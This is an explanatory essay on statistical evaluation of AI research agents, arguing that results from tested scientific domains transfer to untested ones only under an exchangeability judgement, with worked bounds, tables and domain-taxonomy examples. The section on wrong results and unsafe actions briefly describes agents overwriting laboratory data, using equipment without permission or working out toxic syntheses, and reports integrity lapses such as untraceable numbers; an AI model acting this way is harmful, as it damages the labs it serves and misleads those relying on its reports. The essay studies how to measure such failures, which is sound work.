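# Can tested research domains stand in for untested ones? Exchangeability in the evaluation of AI research agents

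## The argument from tested research domains to untested ones

A research agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step research work, such as analysing data or running computational experiments, with little human help. It is usually a language model inside software that lets it search the literature, write and run code, and use the results to continue its work. Companies sell these agents as general-purpose tools. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) introduces a "generalist coordinating agent" with more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors. These cover fields including genomics, proteomics and structural biology, according to The Scientist, a life-science magazine. Claude models have also been used in physics. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), Matt von Hippel, a physicist turned science writer, describes how Claude completed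 a very large calculation in his old subfield about a month after he had challenged AI companies to try.

Scientists in many fields now use such systems. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. According to a Chinese news report on the study, IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), computer science has the largest share of Claude sessions at only 11.9%, ahead of engineering (8.4%) and medicine (7.7%). Even in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, about two thirds of research sessions come from outside computer science. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They may well check more outside the chat, but an agent's failure rate matters more when users check less of its work.

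Developers and academics score AI research agents on test suites, which are fixed collections of tasks grouped by domain. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 40 tasks in 10 domains. In one astronomy task, the agent receives mass and spin estimates for two black holes, along with related literature, and has to work out which ultralight particles the data rule out. A published paper has already done this, but the agent never sees it. A score of 50 out of 100 means that the agent's report matches the paper.

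A domain here is a scientific field or subfield treated as one unit of testing or use. The boundaries between domains are a matter of choice. The "life" domain of *ResearchClawBench*, for example, includes hydrogels, cancer vaccines and signals from DNA-reading nanopores. The failure rate is the share of tasks in a domain that the agent fails, by a criterion stated in advance, such as a score below 50 on *ResearchClawBench*.

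### The inference and its missing step

Suppose a laboratory wants to use an agent in a field that no suite covers. The case for doing so usually goes like this:

1. The agent's failure rate is low in the tested domains.
2. The tested domains resemble the untested ones in whatever respects determine how often the agent fails.
3. Therefore the agent's failure rate is low in the untested domains.

The suite that provides the measurement in step 1 can't also test step 2, because it contains no results from the domains it leaves out. The conclusion still depends on step 2. Statisticians have a precise version of this step called exchangeability, which is roughly the judgement that swapping the domains' labels would not change the probabilities of their results.

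People tend to leave out step 2, and the omission is easiest to see when the conclusion is pessimistic. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems each, in areas such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who proposed the problems. The paper concludes that frontier agents cannot yet execute the research ideas of domain scientists. The result supports that conclusion for those 15 problems. Extending it to scientists in general requires the tested problems to stand in for ecology, pharmacology and every other untested field, and the argument gives no reason to think they do. *ResearchClawBench* is more explicit about one limit, warning that its tasks use existing data, code and literature and so cannot assess work that needs a physical laboratory.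 That still leaves open whether a score in neuroscience is much evidence about performance in psychology, where an agent could also work from existing data.

On both of these suites, the optimistic argument currently fails at step 1 because failure rates are high. Step 2 still matters because agents do much better on other kinds of task, and those successes invite the same extrapolation. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions in a single day. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, gives a reason to doubt that biologists should expect something similar. In mathematics and program search, an agent can generate huge numbers of candidate answers and verify each at negligible cost, while in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only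 partly informative. If agents succeed because they can check answers so easily, mathematics and biomedicine differ in the respect that matters for step 2.

### Runs, tasks and domains

An agent's results vary at three levels, and much of the confusion about how well a suite supports a general claim comes from mixing them up. Results vary between runs when the agent solves a task once and fails it the next time. They vary between tasks when, within chemistry, it predicts molecular properties well but models protein docking badly. They vary between domains when its true failure rate in chemistry as a whole differs from its rate in astronomy, and the between-domain variance measures the size of these differences.

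A little arithmetic shows why effort at one level doesn't make up for neglect at another. Say an evaluator tests D domains, with T tasks in each and R runs of each task, and averages all the results. Write B for the variance between domains, W for the variance between tasks within a domain, and E for the variance between runs of one task. If the domains, tasks and runs are all random draws from large populations, the variance of the average is

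B/D + W/(D × T) + E/(D × T × R).

More runs shrink only the last term. More tasks shrink the last two. Neither touches B/D, which falls only when the evaluator adds domains.

An invented but possible example is an agent that fails 20% of the time overall, with B = 0.01 (so that failure rates typically differ from the overall average by about 10 percentage points), W = 0.05 and E = 0.10. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is then as follows.

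| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 domains, 10 tasks each, 4 runs per task | 200 | 5.9 points |
| 5 domains, 10 tasks each, 100 runs per task | 5,000 | 5.5 points |
| 5 domains, 1,000 tasks each, 100 runs per task | 500,000 | 4.5 points |
| 20 domains, 10 tasks each, 1 run per task | 200 | 3.5 points |

Half a million runs in five domains give an evaluator less information about an untested domain than 200 runs spread over twenty domains. The extra runs and tasks measure the failure rate in each of the five domains almost exactly, but they add no information about a sixth. With only one tested domain, the evaluator cannot estimate B, however many tasks that domain contains.

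All of this concerns the average failure rate across domains. For a laboratory that wants to use the agent in one particular untested field, the uncertainty includes the full 10-point spread between domains as well as the standard error, and testing more domains never removes that spread. Concluding that failure will be low in that field therefore requires a much stronger resemblance between tested and untested domains than concluding that it will be low on average.

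On *ResearchClawBench*, Claude Code, the best of the agents, averages 21.5 points, but it scores 32.3 in physics, 30.2 in astronomy, 9.3 in chemistry and 5.5 in neuroscience. An evaluator who had tested it only in physics and astronomy would have reported an average of about 31, while its average across the other eight domains is about 19. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain this gap, because physics and astronomy are the two highest-scoring domains for all eight agent configurations in the results. The choice of tasks still might, because with about four tasks per domain, nobody can tell whether chemistry is hard for these agents or whether the chemistry papers chosen for the suite happened to be hard.

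A study can also repeat the grading of each run. Lee and colleagues had an automated judge grade each of their 135 papers four times and combined the verdicts by majority vote. This is good practice and reduces noise in the grading, but it leaves the number of problems at 15.

### Wrong results and unsafe actions

An agent can fail in two ways. It may get the science wrong, say by choosing a bad baseline or missing the main effect. It may also act unsafely, by overwriting a laboratory's data, using equipment without permission, or working out how to make something toxic. A capability score measures the first kind of failure. The main scores on *ResearchClawBench*, for instance, depend on how much of the hidden paper's scientific content an agent recovers.

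*Into the Unknown* grades conduct separately from scientific success. One rubric covers integrity, with items such as whether the numbers in the paper can be traced to the experiment logs. Another covers what the scientist asked for, including the results that would count as success. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra passed every integrity item on 11 of its 15 papers but fully met the scientists' success conditions on none of the 15.

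Agents' scores on the two rubrics broadly agree. The same four agents lead on both, in the same order, and the same agent comes last. The rankings match less closely in between. Claude-Opus-5 passed more of the scientific items than its predecessor Claude-Opus-4.8 (67% against 60%) but fewer of the integrity items (60% against 65%). With 15 problems, these differences may well be noise, but they are still a reason not to infer an agent's conduct from its capability score.

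Using a capability score as evidence of safety therefore requires step 2 and the further premise that, in the untested domains, an agent that rarely gets the science wrong also rarely acts unsafely. The leaderboard pattern in *Into the Unknown* gives this premise some support for honesty in computational work, but none for hazards that computational work doesn't contain. In parts of chemistry and biology, a more accurate agent may even be less safe, because the dangerous output there is a correct answer to a question the agent should have declined.

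Testing directly for unsafe actions removes the extra premise but not step 2. The tested and untested domains now have to resemble each other in what the agent is able to damage. An agent that has only had access to a code environment and some public datasets has had no chance to misuse a robot arm or a patient record, so its clean record in those tests is weak evidence that it would act safely in a hospital.

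### A case where the assumption is on the page

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) do state step 2 explicitly. They write about language models in general, and argue that evaluators should measure generality rather than "intelligence". By generality they mean average performance across a whole environment of tasks, which they represent as a probability distribution, Q, over tasks. They argue that evaluating a model on several tasks gives stronger guarantees about its performance on "unseen but related tasks".

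The guarantee takes the form of a bound. The evaluator draws n tasks from Q, independently of one another, and tests the model on m samples from each. (What they call a task is itself a distribution over data, so for research agents it corresponds to a domain, and their samples correspond to individual tasks.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the measured average error and the true average over Q is then at most a constant times

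√((C + ln(n/δ))/m) + √((C + ln(1/δ))/n),

where C reflects the complexity of the class of models under consideration. The first term is the error in measuring each task and shrinks as m grows. The second comes from having seen only n tasks out of the whole environment, and m doesn't appear in it. This is the same lesson as in the table above, arrived at by another route.

Dhar and colleagues also state a tighter bound, in which the estimation error shrinks as the product n × m grows. This bound doesn't follow from the first and can't hold in general. Suppose a model always fails on half the tasks in Q and never fails on the other half, so its true average error is 50%. If it is tested on one task with unlimited samples, the tighter bound implies a measured error of 50%, but the evaluator will see either 0% or 100%. The faster rate would be right if the model had the same error on every task,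 but assuming this for research agents would ignore the variation between tasks that makes them difficult to evaluate.

The looser bound still holds, but it depends on the assumption of independent draws from Q. A thought experiment by Dhar and colleagues shows what happens without that assumption. Three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo, and the one who treats handball and badminton as the relevant tasks builds a robot that fails at polo. Dhar and colleagues use this to argue against fixed benchmarks, and propose specifying a "diverse and representative sample" of tasks at the time of evaluation. But requiring the sample to be "representative" just restates step 2, and they give no procedure for obtaining such a sample.

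Such a procedure would need what survey statisticians call a target population and a sampling frame. The target population is the full set of domains, with their weights, that a claim is about. In the bound, this is Q. The sampling frame is a list of that population from which an investigator can draw. Convenience selection means choosing domains because they are easy to test, without a random draw. Lee and colleagues, for example, looked for papers whose authors they could recruit and whose experiments run entirely in code. Those criteria are sensible for a suite that is difficult to build. But nobody drew the papers from Q, so the bound, even in its looser form, doesn't apply to them unless someone can show on other grounds that they behave like papers drawn from Q.

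## What exchangeability means and what it permits

If the tested domains were not drawn at random, an evaluator needs some other reason to treat untested domains like tested ones. Exchangeability, a weaker condition than random sampling, is the standard way to state that reason precisely. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti introduced the term and proved the main theorem about it in the 1930s.

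### Swapping the labels

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 20 tasks in each of several domains and records whether it took any unsafe action. Write Xᵢ = 1 if it did so in domain i, and Xᵢ = 0 if it didn't. Under the definition in Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, the results X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable if

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X_σ(1) = x₁, …, X_σ(n) = xₙ)

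for every possible list of results x₁, …, xₙ and every reordering σ of the labels 1 to n. This is finite exchangeability. An endless sequence of results is exchangeable if its first n members are exchangeable for every n.

Take three domains: astronomy, chemistry and neuroscience. There are eight possible patterns of results, and exchangeability requires patterns with the same number of failures to have the same probability. An evaluator might, for example, hold these probabilities:

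| Domains with an unsafe action | Number of patterns | Probability of each pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.40 |
| Exactly one | 3 | 0.08 |
| Exactly two | 3 | 0.04 |
| All three | 1 | 0.24 |

Under exchangeability, an unsafe action in chemistry alone and one in astronomy alone are equally probable. Someone who thinks chemistry offers more ways to do harm would disagree, so their probabilities would not be exchangeable.

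These results are exchangeable but not independent. Before any testing, the probability of an unsafe action in neuroscience is 40%. If the agent has already acted unsafely in astronomy and chemistry, it rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.04), or 86%. If the agent was safe in both, it falls to 0.08/(0.40 + 0.08), or 17%. As Fortini and Petrone point out in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, a person who treated the results as independent could learn nothing about the next one from the earlier ones. (When statisticians speak of "independent draws from a population", they mean independent given the make-up of the population. The evaluator doesn't know the make-up, and each result is a clue to it.)

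Exchangeability also differs from random sampling. If an investigator draws domains from a list so that every order is equally likely, the results are exchangeable however much the domains differ. But a person can also judge domains exchangeable without a random draw, because they know of no reason to expect a higher failure rate in one than in another. Fortini and Petrone stress that de Finetti meant exchangeability in this second sense, as an expression of what somebody knows and not as a physical property of the things observed.

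Two evaluators can therefore disagree about whether a suite's domains are exchangeable without either being wrong. An evaluator who has never seen results from *ResearchClawBench* might reasonably treat its ten domains as exchangeable, but one who remembers that physics and astronomy consistently scored highest can't do so when predicting a new agent's scores.

The judgement also commits a person to ignoring the order of the results. A commenter on *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, calls exchangeability unreasonable to believe for this reason, though perhaps still useful in an analysis. If an agent passes in the first five domains of a growing suite and fails in the next five, under exchangeability that is the same evidence as five passes and five failures in any other order. But most people would suspect that something had changed,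 such as the agent or the difficulty of the tasks, and would expect the agent to fail in the next domain too.

### De Finetti's theorem

For an endless exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones, de Finetti proved that there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫ pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(p),

where s is the number of ones among x₁, …, xₙ and the integral runs from 0 to 1. In words, the probabilities are the same as if somebody had picked a share p from μ and then let each domain fail independently with probability p. The converse is also true: any mixture of this kind is exchangeable.

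The share p is the fraction of domains that would fail in the long run, and μ describes the evaluator's uncertainty about p. The share can be fixed but unknown, as in Fortini and Petrone's example of an urn of white and coloured balls, where the person drawing doesn't know the mix of colours. From each draw, that person learns something about the mix, and therefore about the next draw. An evaluator who judges an endless supply of domains to be exchangeable learns about untested domains in the same way.

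Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem to results other than zeros and ones, including failure rates. The single share p then becomes a whole distribution of failure rates across domains, whose variance is the between-domain variance B. Exchangeability puts no upper limit on B. An agent could fail 2% of the time in half of all fields and 90% in the rest, and the fields would still be exchangeable for an evaluator who couldn't tell which were which. People sometimes take "exchangeable" to mean "alike", but it only means that the evaluator can't predict the differences from the labels. (Putting numbers on how large the differences are takes further assumptions, and hierarchical models are the usual way of making them.)

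The theorem can fail for a finite set of domains. The standard counterexample, which Gavalakis and colleagues credit to the statistician Persi Diaconis, has just two results, exactly one of which is a failure:

P(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1) = P(X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0) = 1/2.

Swapping the labels doesn't change the joint distribution, so the pair is exchangeable. If it were a mixture of the kind de Finetti described, the probability of two failures would be the average of p² over μ. That probability is zero, so p would have to be 0 for certain. The probability of no failures is also zero, so by the same argument p would have to be 1 for certain. Since p can't be both, the pair is not such a mixture.

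Cases like this matter less when the tested domains are a small part of a large exchangeable collection. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, considered the first k of n exchangeable results, each of which can take c different values. They showed that the distribution of these k results is within a variation distance of 2ck/n of some mixture of independent results. Variation distance, as Gavalakis and colleagues define it, is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If results are yes-or-no (c = 2) and ten of 1,000 domains are tested, the error in any probability is therefore at most 2 percentage points. If ten of only 40 domains are tested, the bound is 50 points, which is useless.

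The proof compares two ways of drawing balls from an urn. Once the total number of failures among the n domains is fixed, exchangeability makes the tested domains equivalent to balls drawn without replacement. De Finetti's formula corresponds to drawing with replacement. The two methods give nearly the same probabilities when the urn is large and the draws are few. But a large n also makes exchangeability a more demanding assumption, because the evaluator has to judge a thousand domains exchangeable instead of forty.

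### Two calculations from K tested domains

Exchangeability by itself limits the chance that a new domain is worse than every tested one. Suppose an evaluator has tested K domains, is about to enter one more, and measures failure rates the same way in all of them.

1. At most one of the K + 1 domains can have a failure rate strictly higher than all the others. The K + 1 probabilities of being strictly the worst therefore add up to at most 1.
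2. If the domains are exchangeable, these probabilities are all equal.
3. Each of them, including the new domain's, is therefore at most 1/(K + 1).

The argument uses the premise only at step 2. It doesn't depend on independence, the shape of the distribution or the number of tasks in each domain, as long as that number doesn't differ between domains in a way the evaluator knows about. With ten tested domains, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. Lowering it to 5% requires 19 tested domains.

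This bound doesn't limit how much worse the new domain could be. If the highest tested failure rate is 30%, the new one could be 35% or 100%. The bound is also guaranteed only before the results come in. Suppose the evaluator knows that the agent will act unsafely in exactly one of eleven domains but doesn't know which. The domains are exchangeable, and the chance that the agent will act unsafely in the untested one is 1/11. If the agent then acts safely in the other ten, it is certain to act unsafely in the untested one. This is Diaconis's pair with eleven domains instead of two, and it shows that exchangeability alone doesn't make safe results in tested domains evidence of safety in an untested one.

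A different calculation gives a clean record some evidential weight, but it needs a stronger premise. Let p be the share of domains in the target population in which the agent would show a failure under the same test. Suppose the evaluator independently draws K domains from that population and sees no failures.

1. The probability that one drawn domain is clean is 1 − p.
2. The probability that all K are clean is (1 − p)ᴷ.
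3. The evaluator rules out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives solves (1 − p)ᴷ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

| Tested domains, none with a failure | 95% upper limit on the share that would show one |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So after ten clean domains, an evaluator still can't rule out that the agent would show a failure in a quarter of all fields.

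Step 1 assumes that the tested domains come from the population the claim is about. Step 2 multiplies probabilities, which requires the draws to be independent once p is fixed. Exchangeability among the K + 1 domains doesn't guarantee this. In the eleven-domain example, p is 1/11, and multiplying gives a 39% chance that all ten tested domains are clean, but the real chance is 9%. De Finetti's theorem justifies the multiplication if the evaluator judges an endless supply of domains exchangeable. If the supply is finite but large compared with K, Diaconis and Freedman's result justifies it approximately.

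In a small population, the limit can mislead readers about the untested domains because it applies to the share of all domains, including those already tested and found clean. In the eleven-domain example, the overall share is 9%, well below the 26% limit, but the share among the untested domains is 100%.

The figures in the table are confidence limits, so the second row does not mean there is a 95% probability that p is below 26%. That probability would depend on μ, the evaluator's uncertainty before testing. An evaluator who had excellent reasons to think p was about 30% should find ten clean domains mildly surprising and still think p is about 30%.

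The words "under the same test" also matter because a short test can miss rare unsafe actions. If an agent acts unsafely in one task in 100 in some field, a 20-task test will find no unsafe actions about 82% of the time. The calculation will therefore usually count such a field as clean, although a laboratory that ran thousands of tasks there would see dozens of unsafe actions.

### Forecasting performance in an unseen domain

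Economists have the same problem when they fit a model to one group of people and use it to predict another. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) construct forecast intervals for the error a model will make in an unobserved domain. They assume that each domain, meaning its data-generating process and sample size, is an independent draw from a single unknown distribution. In a footnote, they add that exchangeability would be enough. Domains can differ in any way, provided the analyst couldn't have predicted the pattern of differences in advance.

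Their method starts with data from n domains. The analyst fits the model on r of them, measures its error on another, and repeats this for every possible choice of domains. Take an error level that at least a fraction τ of these trials don't exceed. The error in a new domain will then be at or below that level with probability at least

τ × (n − r)/(n + 1).

The reason is a counting argument much like the one for the worst domain. If all n + 1 domains are exchangeable, the trial that matters is equally likely to be any of the trials one could run with n + 1 domains. A fraction (n − r)/(n + 1) of those trials don't involve the new domain, and the analyst has already seen their errors. An evaluator who tests a finished agent fits nothing to the tested domains, so r is 0. Raising τ to 1 makes the error level the worst tested result, and the formula becomes n/(n + 1), which is one minus the 1/(K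 + 1) bound, with K = n.

Andrews and colleagues applied the method to 44 groups of experimental subjects who had said how much certain money they would accept in place of a gamble. They compared two economic theories of choice under risk, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with two general machine-learning methods. When they trained and tested within a single group, both machine-learning methods had lower errors than the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The differences were small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times that of a random forest, one of the machine-learning methods. The ranking reversed when they trained on one group and predicted another, so accuracy within a group was a poor guide to which method would predict well in a new one. The 86% forecast intervals overlapped, but their upper ends were roughly twice as high for the machine-learning methods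 as for the economic models.

The answer also depended on what counted as a domain. Thirty of the groups came from one international study in which nearly all the countries used the same 28 gambles. Among those 30 groups, the machine-learning and economic models had almost the same intervals for raw error. When the team re-sorted the same data so that each gamble was a domain, the machine-learning methods again did far worse, so they had trouble with new gambles rather than new people. This suggests that a test suite that varies the subject matter but keeps the data format fixed could make a research agent look more general than it is.

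Those 30 groups also make exchangeability somewhat less plausible. An analyst who knows that 30 of the 44 came from one study has reason to expect them to resemble each other more than they resemble the other 14. Andrews and colleagues checked this by treating each of the 14 source papers as one domain, and the machine-learning methods still transferred worse. But using fewer domains weakens the guarantee. By their formula, an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile is guaranteed an 86% chance of covering the new result when n is 44, but only 78% when n is 14. If one team built several of the domains in an agent suite from a common template, an evaluator has the same choice between counting those domains separately and grouping them.

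They also relax the assumption by letting the new domain come from a different distribution than the observed domains. The conclusions an analyst can draw then depend on how much the analyst knows about the ratio between the two distributions, which is how much more probable any given set of data is in the new domain's distribution than in the old one.

If the analyst knows the ratio, they can reweight the observed domains to match. If they only know that it lies between 1/Γ and Γ, the guarantee drops to τ × (n − r)/(n + Γ²), and the error level has to be the worst that any ratio in that range allows. For an agent tested in ten domains, a Γ of 2 raises the limit on the chance that the new domain is worse than all ten from 9% to 29%. A Γ of 3 raises it to 47%. If the analyst knows nothing about the ratio, Andrews and colleagues offer no interval, only ways of comparing two models. (Prospect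 theory's worst-case upper limit stays at or below the random forest's for every Γ.)

 Γ is a judgement about how different the new field might be, and its value lies in giving people a number to argue over.

### When a difference is known

Often the evaluator has a more specific worry than Γ can represent. For example, all ten tested domains might be purely computational while the new one needs laboratory work. Most people would expect an agent to fail at a different rate when it has to deal with contaminated samples and miscalibrated instruments, so swapping the new domain's label with a tested domain's would change the probabilities. The eleven domains would then not be exchangeable, and neither calculation would apply to the new one.

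Conditional exchangeability may still hold. In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1981) define units as exchangeable in a result X given a feature Y if reordering units with the same value of Y leaves the joint probabilities of their results unchanged. An evaluator might judge computational domains exchangeable with each other, and laboratory domains exchangeable with each other, without judging domains exchangeable across the two groups.

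Both calculations then work within a group, and K is the number of tested domains in that group. Suppose a suite has eight computational domains and two that need a laboratory, and the new field needs a laboratory. The chance that the new field is worse than every tested domain of its kind is at most 1/3, compared with 1/11 when all ten domains counted. If neither laboratory domain showed a failure, and both were drawn independently from the population of such domains, the upper limit on the share of that population that would show a failure is 78%. If the suite has no laboratory domains, K is 0 and both limits are 100%.

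Each additional feature divides the suite further. Three yes-or-no features, such as laboratory work, human subjects and confidential data, create eight groups, so a suite of ten domains has about one per group. Evaluators therefore have to choose between comparisons that are hard to believe and comparisons with almost no data.

Fields that match on any chosen set of features still differ in other ways. Lindley and Novick quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who held that every population contains subgroups with different rates, and that a probability applies to an individual only when nobody can tell which subgroup the individual belongs to. By this standard, an evaluator can judge two fields exchangeable even if they differ, provided the evaluator cannot see the difference.

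The judgement also applies to one result at a time. Lindley and Novick note that units can be exchangeable in X without being exchangeable in Y. An evaluator might have no reason to expect more scientific errors in virology than in materials science, but still expect more dangerous outputs in virology.

### Data and faith

Most statistical procedures, Lindley and Novick complain, concentrate on the data and neglect the connection to the case where somebody wants to use them. Their best-known example shows that the data can't supply this connection. They imagine 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment, and then the same numbers for 80 plants of two varieties:

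| | Treated patients, or white plants | Untreated patients, or black plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men, or tall plants | 60% | 70% |
| Women, or short plants | 20% | 30% |
| All together | 50% | 40% |

The percentages are recovery rates for the patients and rates of high yield for the plants. Treated patients recovered more often overall, but less often among both men and women. This can happen because three quarters of the treated patients were men, who recover more often than women with or without the treatment. For a new patient who is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the chance of recovery is 40% with the treatment and 50% without it, so the doctor should withhold it. A farmer with the same table should plant the white variety, because variety affects height and planting white produces more tall plants.

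The numbers in the two examples are identical, but the right decisions are opposite because Lindley and Novick make different judgments about exchangeability. They judge patients exchangeable given their sex and treatment, and plants exchangeable given their variety alone.

Evaluators of research agents can meet both versions. Whether a field needs laboratory work is settled before the agent starts, like a patient's sex, so if two agents were tested on different mixtures of fields, evaluators should compare them separately on fields that need laboratory work and fields that don't. The number of experiments an agent chooses to run is a result of the agent, like a plant's height. Comparing two agents only on tasks where they ran equally many experiments could hide what makes one of them better.

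Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993), in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, go further and argue that judgements of similarity are more basic than probability and underlie all statistical work, even work without a probability model. They ask how far data can support such judgements and how far the judgements must rely on "pure faith".

Test results for a research agent can count against exchangeability among the tested domains, for instance if the agent consistently does worse in laboratory fields, and formal tests exist for this. But judging that an untested field resembles the tested ones requires other knowledge, such as why the agent fails and whether the same causes are present in the new field. Where nobody has that knowledge, "faith" seems a fair word for assuming that the new field is exchangeable with the tested ones.

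With a random draw, an evaluator has to take less of this on trust. Lindley and Novick, writing about how experimenters assign treatments, don't think randomness is strictly necessary. They accept a careful, deliberate choice, provided the person making it believes it is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. For them, the advantage of a random mechanism is that other people will believe this too.

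## What the population of research domains could be

Drawing research domains at random requires a list of them. Librarians, funders and database companies have made such lists, with anywhere from four to several thousand categories. The claim that an agent fails in 5% of research domains therefore means something different on each list.

### Existing lists of the sciences

OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, sorts works into 4,516 topics, such as "Geological and Geochemical Analysis". According to OpenAlex's *Topics*, the catalogue's developers created the topics by clustering works that frequently cite each other, and used a language model to name each cluster. They placed the topics in 252 subfields, 26 fields and 4 very broad groups, using the subject categories of Scopus, a commercial database. Keywords are a finer alternative, and OpenAlex has about 1.9 million of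 them, according to its *Aboutness Overview*.

Australia and New Zealand have an official scheme for research statistics, with 23 divisions, 213 groups and 1,967 fields according to the University of Adelaide (2021). ARDC's *ANZSRC 2020* explains that divisions follow broad disciplines and that the groups within a division share a methodology, a knowledge domain or a perspective. Committees have to use a lot of judgement in applying that rule. The Australian Research Council's *ANZSRC Review Outcomes Paper* describes a two-year review, with heavy involvement from researchers, that made significant changes throughout. According to Clarivate's *Australia ERA FoR*, these included splitting medicine into two divisions, adding a division for Indigenous studies and removing the technology division. The research database Dimensions adapted the scheme for its own use. Its *What is the background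 behind the Fields of Research (FoR) classification system?* reports that it dropped Indigenous studies and the catch-all "other" categories, which left 22 divisions and 171 groups. So two people who both drew from "the official scheme" could be using different lists.

On the preprint server arXiv, authors choose the category of their own papers, so the boundaries between categories depend partly on where authors expect to find readers.

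At least one benchmark for AI systems, *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026), comes with its own taxonomy of research domains. The benchmark tests models with questions about simulated research data. Bentham and Srikumar say the taxonomy is meant to capture most areas of active empirical science and make the simulated data diverse, not to be especially accurate. It is fine for that purpose but odd as a population, because it has 17 domains in neuroscience, almost as many as in physics (18) and more than in chemistry (12) or computer science (11). An evaluator who gave every domain the same chance of selection would pick neuroscience more often than chemistry only because the taxonomy divides neuroscience more finely.

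| List | Units, from broadest to finest | Basis of the divisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAlex | 4; 26; 252; 4,516 | Citations between papers at the finest level, Scopus categories above it |
| Australia and New Zealand | 23; 213; 1,967 | Committee judgement about discipline, method, subject and perspective |
| *InfiniteScienceGym* | 22; 244; 780 | Broad coverage and variety |

After choosing a list of domains, an evaluator still has to choose the level at which to sample from it. Science as Data's *Topic Search* breaks down OpenAlex's topics by broad group, with 1,571 in the physical sciences, 1,487 in the social sciences, 844 in the health sciences and 614 in the life sciences. If an agent fails in every life-science topic and nowhere else, an evaluator who draws topics directly has a 14% chance of finding a failure on each draw. The chance is 25% if the evaluator first picks one of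 the four groups and then a topic within it, as Bentham and Srikumar do with their fields.

The level also affects how accurate de Finetti's formula is. The formula is a close approximation when an evaluator tests ten of 4,516 exchangeable topics, but it can be far off when the evaluator tests ten of 26 fields.

Nobody designed these lists to predict where an AI agent will fail. A cluster of papers that cite each other may include both computer simulations and laboratory experiments, which are very different tasks for an agent. Other ways of dividing research might work better. Alongside the official fields, the Australian Bureau of Statistics classifies research by purpose and by type of activity. The activity types are pure basic research, strategic basic research, applied research and experimental development. Whether any of these classifications predicts failure better than subject matter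 does is an empirical question.

### Splitting a domain

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent in ten domains and it fails only in chemistry, which is 10% of them. A colleague thinks chemistry is too broad and replaces it with five subfields. Without running any new tasks, the colleague regroups the chemistry results and finds that the agent failed in all five subfields. It has now failed in 5 of 14 domains, or 36%.

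Splitting domains can also make an agent look better. If an agent shows no failures in ten independently drawn domains, the 95% upper limit on the share of domains where it would show one is 26%. If the evaluator divides each domain into six subfields, all without failures, and puts 60 into the same formula, the limit falls to 5%. But the formula assumes independent draws, and the evaluator has still made only ten, each of which brought in six related subfields.

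A finer division sometimes shows where in a domain the agent failed. An evaluator might mark a domain as failing if the agent takes any unsafe action in it. If the only unsafe action in chemistry happened in organic chemistry, the split gives 1 failing domain in 14, or 7%. But this figure isn't comparable with the old 10%, because each subfield contains fewer tasks than a whole domain and so offers fewer chances to observe an unsafe action.

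The arithmetic problem is easy to fix. Chemistry counted for a tenth of the total before the split, so each of its five subfields should count for a fiftieth. The agent then fails in 10% of the total however we divide chemistry. It is harder to justify giving chemistry a tenth of the total.

### Weights for different decisions

A target population needs a list of domains and a weight for each. In the following invented example, the weights change while the agent's failure rates stay the same.

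| Domain | Failure rate | Equal weight | Weight by papers | Weight by expected use | Weight by possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 4% | 20% | 10% | 70% | 5% |
| Astronomy | 10% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Materials science | 16% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| Clinical medicine | 30% | 20% | 65% | 8% | 30% |
| Virology | 40% | 20% | 5% | 2% | 60% |
| **Weighted average** | | **20%** | **25%** | **9%** | **34%** |

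All four averages are correct, but they answer different questions.

A company that runs the agent and wants to know how many failures to expect next month should use the 9% figure, from which it can also estimate roughly how many people it needs to check the work. A research funder might care more about the 25% figure, which is how often agents would fail if they took over today's research in proportion to what each field publishes. Equal weights suit a developer who wants an agent that works across many subjects and doesn't want computer science to mask the results in other fields. They are also the weights most sensitive to how domains are split, because every new boundary changes them.

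The harm-weighted figure is for someone deciding whether to restrict the agent, such as a regulator or a university's biosafety committee. It is an index, not a share, and it ignores how often people use the agent in each field. To find out where harm is likely to come from, the regulator has to multiply each field's failure rate, expected use and harm per failure. If the harm weights in the table stand for the damage from one failure, clinical medicine accounts for about half the expected harm and virology for a third, even though virology has both the higher failure rate and the more damaging failures. A committee worried about a single catastrophe might reasonably ignore the averages and look at virology alone.

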